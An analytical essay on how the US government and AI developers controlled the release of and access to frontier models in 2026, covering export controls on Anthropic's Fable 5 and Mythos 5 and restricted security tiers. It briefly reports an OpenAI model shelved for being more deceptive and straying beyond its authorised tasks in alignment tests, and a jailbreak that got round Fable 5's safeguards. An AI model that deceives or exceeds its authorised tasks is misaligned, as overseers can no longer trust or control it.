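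If refusing carried no penalty, OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 without approval. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites an anonymous source who said that Washington had cautioned the company against doing so. The report relies on that one person, but OpenAI also had Anthropic's recent experience to consider. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fear of an export order therefore can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, though it may explain why the company accepted stricter terms than it had expected.

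A threat can work even if officials never carry it out. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. Waiting 13 days to release it, as OpenAI did, would cost the developer $130 million. Launching at once would avoid that loss but risk an order taking the model off the market for 20 days. The order would cost the developer $200 million in sales and, let's assume, another $450 million from customers who left for a competitor. The developer would do better to wait if it thought the chance of such an order was above 20 percent, because 20 percent of $650 million is $130 million. If no customers left for good, the threshold would be 65 percent. When the government has recently issued one such order, developers can find a 20 percent chance plausible even if officials say little.

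Pressure can also come from outside the government. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers join a voluntary scheme, customers and competitors will start to treat it as the normal standard of care. A company that stayed out would then have to explain why, and its reputation could suffer.

"De facto licence" therefore fairly describes how the government handled GPT-5.6, although nobody outside the talks knows what OpenAI had to do to pass. The term fits later releases less well, because there is little public evidence that officials decided when or to whom OpenAI could release GPT-6.2. The June order requires no permission, as the White House says, but a formal licence would give developers some protection that they lack now. A company refused a licence can normally demand reasons and go to court, while a company that agrees to a request to wait has no decision to challenge. The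 June order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

### When companies delay their own models

Developers have also held back models for their own reasons. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

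Anthropic went further by delaying training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, to start the main training run for its next model so that it could improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

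These decisions show that companies still have a great deal of control over timing. The government's request delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days, while OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1. Anthropic delayed training, a stage that the June order barely reaches. A developer may ask whether a model under development is covered, but the review happens shortly before release, and the order gives officials no say over when training starts.

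Developers' decisions to hold back their own models are weaker evidence against the licence argument than they may appear. A licensed drug company can also abandon a medicine that its regulator would have approved. Developers can still decide against a release, but Conner claims that they can no longer go ahead with one without the government's agreement. The best evidence against him would be a developer that released a frontier model after officials had asked it to wait, and suffered no consequences. OpenAI could have gone ahead despite such a request in June, but chose not to.

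## Can export law cut off access to a commercial model?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer filters and was available only to organisations that Anthropic had invited to use it for defence against hackers. Three days later the Commerce Department placed both products under export controls, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers worldwide.

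Export law usually applies to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. A customer of a hosted model receives only its replies, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it is doubtful that the law allows this.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that users could jailbreak the models (get round their safeguards), according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

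Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Export law broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee. The order therefore covered a customer in Toronto, a German student in Boston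 and many of Anthropic's researchers.

Formally, this was a licence requirement, not a ban. Anthropic could apply through the department's online portal, according to Cyber Security News's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. But the licences were to be "individually validated", which suits a company shipping machines to a few known buyers much better than one serving hundreds of millions of people.

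Anthropic announced the shutdown the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address gives only a rough location, so it cannot identify foreign nationals living in the United States. If the service had 100 million foreign users, even a check that stopped 99.9 percent of them would have let 100,000 through. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent, so the company could have been liable for a separate offence for each of those users.

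A company willing to take more risk might have read the letter more narrowly. Lutnick wrote about exporting "the models", which could mean copies of the weights, and Anthropic was not sending those to its customers. But two weeks later, Commerce exempted certain customers and their foreign employees from the licence requirement. They would not have needed an exemption if the order had never covered the use of hosted models.

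### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI chief, gave the administration's account. He said officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

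Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a fuller account that Anthropic published after two weeks of checking, reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

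Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence from either side, because outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat it and the administration has published no technical evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers tried, so a more determined attacker might have got something worse from Fable 5. Anthropic's first statement also left out the exploit code.

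The two sides also disagree about what happened before the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know this, and had said at the launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. The two sides disagreed about how serious a failure had to be before a company should withdraw a product.

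Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and no other developer received such an order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. However, the complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. An official told Axios that no other model had yet reached Mythos's level, and that any that did would also have to go through the administration.

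### The terms of the return

Commerce began to loosen the order on 26 June. In a second letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export control.

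The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government cared more about who used the model than about its filters, since officials could vet a short list of infrastructure operators but not the general public. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, noted that the continued restriction showed officials were still wary of wide access, even with Anthropic's added limits.

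On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic said researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick issued the order, and had found both extraordinarily strong.

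Lutnick based the withdrawal partly on promises from Anthropic. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company agreed to:

- look for security risks and report them;
- work with the government on how it releases current and future models;
- disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. This goes further than Executive Order 14409, the June order on pre-release review, which lets developers decline to take part. Anthropic could still decline in theory, but it would risk losing its foreign customers again. The reserved right gives officials continuing influence over how Anthropic releases its models, though the controls lasted only 18 days.

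Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A week later, a White House official discussing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 said companies didn't need permission to release a model.

### The "is informed" letter and its legal basis

The order of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for certain exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control office, can issue such a letter without a public rule, and the letter takes effect immediately. BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it publishes a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.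 The 12 June letter was new in that it covered every foreign person in the world.

BIS still needs a legal power to support each letter. Lutnick cited one provision of a statute and one of a regulation.

**50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It expressly mentions interim controls imposed "by informing a person that a license is required", which fits the letter well. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, as set out in U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, several agencies must work together and give the public a chance to comment. Commerce could hardly have done this for two models in the three days after their launch, so it would need to show that it had already identified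 a wider category of technology that included them.

Section 4817, which Lutnick cited, also bars Commerce from using this power on anything described in section 1702(b), a part of sanctions law that protects the free movement of "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this protection as a limit on sanctions that export rules lack, but Congress included it in section 4817. No court has decided whether a model or its replies count as informational materials.

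**15 C.F.R. § 744.22** is part of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS issues under the 2018 Act. It requires a licence for exports intended for military-intelligence use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and certain other countries, and lets BIS warn a company that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk of such use. A powerful hacking tool plausibly carries that risk. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the US law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the reported capabilities gave the finding of unacceptable risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

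The government can argue that a narrower order would have been useless. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a Canadian name, or ask a friend in Paris to pass on the replies. This is a good reason for the order to reach beyond the listed countries, but it does not explain why the order drew the line at nationality. The officer could just as easily claim to be American, and an American could also pass on the replies.

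Both powers cover only an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, so the order could apply to ordinary customers only if answering their prompts counted as one of these.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The most relevant definitions of "export" in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) are sending an item out of the United States and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second is called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing recipe.

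Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone was not enough. A person who sends prompts to Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the order came. An agency can change its position, but courts usually expect it to explain why, and Lutnick gave no explanation in his letter.

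The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people can't readily read. So a company may give a foreign employee in California a program in object code without a deemed-export licence, even if it would need one to show her the source code. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* also excludes unclassified technology and software from the rules once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on.

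| | Foreign employee in the US who handles weights | Foreign user abroad | Foreign user in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person receives | The model itself | Replies | Replies |
| Military-intelligence risk (§ 744.22) | Needs evidence about the employee or the laboratory's security | Strongest for users linked to the listed countries | Needs evidence that replies are reaching those countries |
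| Export or release (§§ 734.13, 734.15) | Probably a deemed export | Only if a reply itself contains a controlled item | Only if a reply reveals controlled technology or source code |
| Object-code exclusion | Helps only if weights count as object code | Does not apply, since sending object code abroad is an export | Helps by analogy, since the user sees even less than someone who holds object code |
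| Published exception | Does not apply to secret weights | Covers replies that repeat published information | Covers replies that repeat published information |

The government's case is strongest when applied to the employee. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), because they are the technology itself. An employee could argue that weights are long lists of numbers that nobody can read, much like object code. Neither Rozenshtein nor Harvard Law Review takes that view, though no court has settled it. Controlling weights would also disrupt American AI companies, because foreign researchers do much of their work. In June, such controls risked locking out some of the people best able to fix Fable 5.

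Harvard Law Review argues that the exception for published material gives Anthropic a plausible defence because the software was widely available. This argument seems weak because the public could pay to use Fable 5 but could not obtain the model itself, and Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries. The defence is even weaker for Mythos 5, which only invited organisations could use. The exception does protect many individual replies, such as an explanation of a published textbook, because they release no new information.

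The gap in section 4817 affects all three people equally because the section depends on whether Commerce had identified the technology, not on who receives it.

### The best case for the government

The government's most promising argument concerns the model's replies. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a missile schematic is equally dangerous in a leaked file and in a chat window, and that the legal definitions depend on what information does, not on who or what produced it. On this view, the developer is the exporter because it decides who may use the model and with what safeguards, and it remains liable even if a user tricks the model. The exception for published information often does not apply, because a model can combine scattered facts into something new and gives each reply to one person rather than to the public.

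The essay has some evidence that this can happen. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers with ordinary questions and no jailbreaks. Each model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under the State Department's separate controls on defence technology. The testers did not check the information by building anything, so the result is a proof of concept. Cyberattack software is more relevant to Fable 5, and Rozenshtein thinks BIS could arguably control replies that help someone develop or use such software.

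If some replies need a licence and the developer can't reliably filter them, the government can argue for stopping all access until the developer can. But this argument doesn't fit the letter very well. Lutnick restricted two whole models without identifying any controlled item that their replies would help someone make. Most replies concern essays, spreadsheets and ordinary code, and a future reply that nobody has requested is at most potential access. The Just Security essay advises against demanding that developers stop every controlled reply, because no filter can. It also recommends checking whether foreign models can do the same things, and Anthropic reports that Kimi K2.7 could.

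A second argument relies on distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A foreign laboratory that collects enough outputs can copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights, so giving foreigners access to the model might slowly transfer the technology. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this danger because it has often accused foreign companies of distillation.

Harvard Law Review argues that engineers can also reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet BIS still allows a company to give object code to foreigners in the United States. If the chance of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make sharing a model's replies one. The comparison works for the student in Boston but not for the customer in Toronto, because the BIS rule does not cover object code sent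 abroad. Even abroad, though, distillation takes a very large number of queries, so Commerce could have addressed the danger by requiring Anthropic to limit bulk use, without affecting someone who asks ten questions a day.

The government can also argue that a rule with public comment can take months, while a real cyberweapon could do its damage in days. Amodei had argued shortly before the order that governments should be able to block a dangerous release, though he wanted outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The need for speed is a reason to have an emergency power somewhere in the law, but it isn't evidence that Congress put one in the export statute.

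Sanctions law would not have been an easier route. The Treasury already uses its emergency powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, which is a better precedent for controlling a service. But those powers exempt informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Another emergency order, on foreign threats to US communications technology, was mainly designed for imports.

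The Commerce Department therefore had a fairly strong claim to authority over the model's weights but a weak one over ordinary access to the model, whether the user was in Toronto or Boston. A court might still have been reluctant to overrule a national security finding within days.

### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

An Anthropic customer took this question to court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under the 2018 Act and that Fable 5 and its replies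 were protected informational materials.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit ended before a court answered that question. A short-lived order is hard to challenge because the government can withdraw it before a judge rules, and the company it targets usually cares more about restoring its product than setting a precedent.

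Congress could settle part of the dispute by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items that export rules already cover. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The government could answer that lawmakers sometimes confirm a power an agency already has, and courts are cautious about inferring much from a bill that has not become law.

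The Act would make it much easier to bring remote use under Commerce's licensing power. Commerce would still have to show that the model was a controlled item, and the interim power in section 4817 would still depend on the process for identifying technologies. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked why other models with similar abilities, including open-weight ones, remained unrestricted.

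### Two earlier attempts at control

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a general rule that put model weights under export control for the first time and limited sales of advanced chips to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The rule covered weights but not the use of a hosted model, so it would have restricted the employee who handles weights but neither of the two users. In its letter to Anthropic, the Trump administration therefore went further than the rule it had rejected as too burdensome, though the letter applied to only one company.

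The older comparison is strong encryption, which the US government treated as a weapon in the 1990s and restricted for export. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. In 1999, in a suit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals court held that controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court could rule again.

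Officials wrote special rules to control encryption, which they would not have needed if the ordinary definitions had been enough. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) reproduces a version of these rules that kept some encryption software under control "even when publicly available", although most other published software was exempt. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still defined export separately for encryption, covering both source code and object code. BIS had written no such rules for AI models before it sent the letter to Anthropic.

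The encryption controls largely failed because PGP was small and ran on any home computer. A hosted frontier model is much easier to control, since one company can switch it off for everyone within hours. The First Amendment argument may also be weaker for weights, because judges protected source code partly on the grounds that programmers read it to exchange ideas, and nobody reads weights that way. But a ban on a model's written replies could raise a stronger First Amendment claim than the encryption controls did.

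### What export law can still reach after publication

An order like the one of 12 June would achieve very little against an open-weight model, because a licence requirement imposed on the developer would not delete copies that people had already downloaded. Published software is also generally outside the export rules. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* describes this as one of the advantages of developing software openly.

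The exception applies only once the weights are public. Until then they are a secret file on a company's servers, and Commerce could try to require a licence before the company posts them. After that, an order to the developer would be too late. BIS could also change the exception, as it once did for encryption, to keep certain weights controlled after publication. Such a rule might stop large American companies from hosting the files or helping foreign users with them, but it would not reach a copy on a server abroad.

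Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. Computing hardware is the most obvious one, and BIS already requires licences for many chip exports. Unpublished improvements to open models are another. If a company adapts an open model for cyberattacks and doesn't publish its version, sending that version abroad could need a licence even though the original is freely available.

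The Remote Access Security Act could also let BIS decide whether a foreign customer may rent advanced chips in an American data centre, because those chips are controlled items. The bill would not directly restrict remote use of an open model, since published weights are normally outside the export rules, but it could restrict access to the chips that run it. The customer could still rent chips elsewhere or buy a smaller machine, and if Moonshot or another Chinese company published the model, there would be no US developer for Commerce to send a letter to.

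## Who is allowed to use the most capable models?

AI companies turn people away from frontier models every day because of where they live, who owns their employer or what they want the model to do. Governments rarely block users through export orders. By December 2026, a user who wanted a model's full hacking abilities could have to pass country, ownership and identity checks and apply for a special security tier. A few models also had a closed partner programme, and government officials may have helped choose its members.

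### Country, ownership and identity

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China or Russia. The companies can block sign-ups from unlisted countries, but determined customers can disguise their location or buy through a reseller.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* added an ownership test. A company can't use Claude, wherever it operates, if businesses headquartered in an unsupported region directly or indirectly own more than 50 percent of it. This rules out the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, even if all its staff work in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services.

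Identity checks are strictest for security work, because a request to break into a system looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the system's owner. OpenAI verifies the identity of people who want its less restricted security tools, monitors how they use them and makes them sign legal statements. From 1 September 2026 it also required individual users of these tools to log in with a hardware security key, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

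### Can access rules stop distillation?

Anthropic also gave distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a reason for its ownership test. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

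The Chinese officials were right that distillation is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors, and opening accounts under false names to get round those terms is quite different from shrinking one's own model. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

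Access rules can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably can't prevent it while a model is on general sale. Suppose a laboratory wants 10 million answers and the provider limits each account to 500 requests a day. The laboratory could collect them in 100 days with 200 accounts. If the provider checked identities, the laboratory would need 200 real people to lend their names, which a well-funded company could manage. Cutting the limit to 50 requests a day would raise the number of accounts needed to 2,000, but it would drive away honest software firms that send thousands of requests a day.

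A closed programme is a much stronger defence against distillation, since a competitor can't simply sign up and heavy use by one of a few hundred known partners is easy to notice. This protection ends with the general release. For models already on sale, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers have a way to report distillation attacks to a designated government agency. This could help because each developer sees only its own accounts, while an agency could notice the same group buying from several companies.

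### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partner organisations, including Cisco and Cloudflare, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic did not release the model publicly because it believed no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

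On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, as well as suppliers and nonprofits whose code many other organisations use. Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

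This test favours software that many people share over software that a few people badly need. A browser maker passes easily, while the only supplier of a country's ambulance dispatch system might not. The test is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out many organisations where an attack could kill people.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has an application process instead of an invitation list. Since August 2026 it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw, and includes models that OpenAI trained specially for security.

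Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, but normally only approved businesses can get Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how far the applicant could "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Signing a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval. Customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product for others.

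At the end of November the tiers worked like this for some of OpenAI's main models:

| Model | Ordinary customer | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
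| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

Blue users are falling behind as the models improve. They can use the newest models, but on the same terms as any other customer. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, the company said it would extend the model's full cybersecurity abilities to Blue users once it was confident in the safeguards. Nearly three months later, Blue users had those abilities only if their organisation also had Red approval.

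The gap between the tiers is large for the most sensitive work. OpenAI measured how often its models carried out requests such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95 percent of them, against 1.5 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 percent for the same model with Blue access. On OpenAI's other tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks, finding new flaws and judging how serious they were, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder attack-building test with the standard limit on steps and on a test that rewarded detailed reports of the flaws a model found.

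### Government selection and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government influenced these lists before it had a formal programme to do so. Around the beginning of May, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to 70 more organisations, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power. A month later Anthropic announced the much larger expansion, saying it had worked closely with the government and others for several weeks. In June officials reportedly approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to roughly 100 listed organisations, according to Quartz (2026).

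Specialists disagree about who chooses the early "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to "government-selected" partners, while The Record reported that developers are to choose them with the government. The order's wording is closer to The Record's account, but a joint choice does little to protect a developer that can't risk disagreeing with the government.

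The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Three days later CNBC, citing one anonymous source, reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. CNBC also reported that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. A White House official replied that such decisions belong to the companies, as an official had also said about GPT-5.6.

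Gold Eagle's public description gives little support to what CNBC's sources said. The White House (2026) described a system that collects reports of flaws, ranks them by urgency and coordinates the checks, and it mentioned no role in choosing who receives a model. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the initiative mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. The administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day. Still, a body that knows which organisations run critical software and which of them have unrepaired flaws would be well placed to advise on who should get a model first. Officials could give that advice informally without changing the clearinghouse's published purpose.

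After the August framework for testing models, it was still unclear which trusted partners would get early access or whether foreign governments could qualify, according to Axios. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that outsiders did not understand how the programme worked.

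### Who decides in December 2026?

Developers decide what access most people get. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT in a supported country can use GPT-6.2 Astra with its ordinary safeguards. Users who want fewer refusals apply to OpenAI, whose published rules don't include approval by a government official. OpenAI expanded Daybreak less than a month after CNBC reported that its future was in doubt, and Anthropic continued Glasswing after Commerce lifted its export controls. These facts are evidence against the strongest version of CNBC's report, in which the White House would control every partner list.

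Governments are more likely to influence who first gets to use a new and unusually dangerous model. OpenAI gave Astra's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. It would not name the organisations to Fortune, so outsiders can't know whether officials added or removed any. Anthropic's pause on general releases may make the choice of early users more important, because some of its next models could reach only chosen partners for a while.

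The right to choose users has therefore moved only partly from developers to the government. Developers still handle applications for access and can turn down anyone they like. The government limited a list of approved users in June, but there is little public evidence that it does so routinely.

### Do defenders patch first?

The argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get an equally good model. By this argument, restriction works only if defenders finish the repairs in time.

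The best evidence comes from organisations that scanned their own code. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Because Mozilla controls Firefox, it could repair the flaws itself and send the fixes to everyone. Anthropic did not give a total for how many flaws its partners had fixed.

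Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious ones to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier found the low number of fixes strange and criticised the company for withholding the details that would let others check its claims.

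Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the numbers again almost five months after the launch. The total had grown to 26,153, but Anthropic's public ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed, or 0.8 percent. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. His percentage makes the programme look worse than it was, because only roughly 2,500 of the 26,153 had reached a maintainer. The ledger marked 8 percent of those as fixed. Garrity's firm sells data on software flaws, but he worked from Anthropic's published figures.

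He also found signs that the model exaggerates. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as serious, while maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. Reports that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates outnumbered the fixes. Maintainers have to spend time on false and overrated reports too, which slows down real repairs.

Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty. People still had to confirm each one, write a fix and get users to install it. This weakens the case for giving more outsiders a powerful tool to scan other people's code, since they would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws, but strengthens the case for giving access to organisations that can fix their own code. Businesses using Anthropic's security product with Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

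The head start may also be short. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By mid-July, about 100 days after Glasswing began, CNBC reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Catching up in general ability doesn't necessarily mean catching up in hacking, but defenders can't count on having a year.

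### What restriction costs

Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The Glasswing programme had invited about 200, or roughly one in a thousand even if only 200,000 needed the tools.

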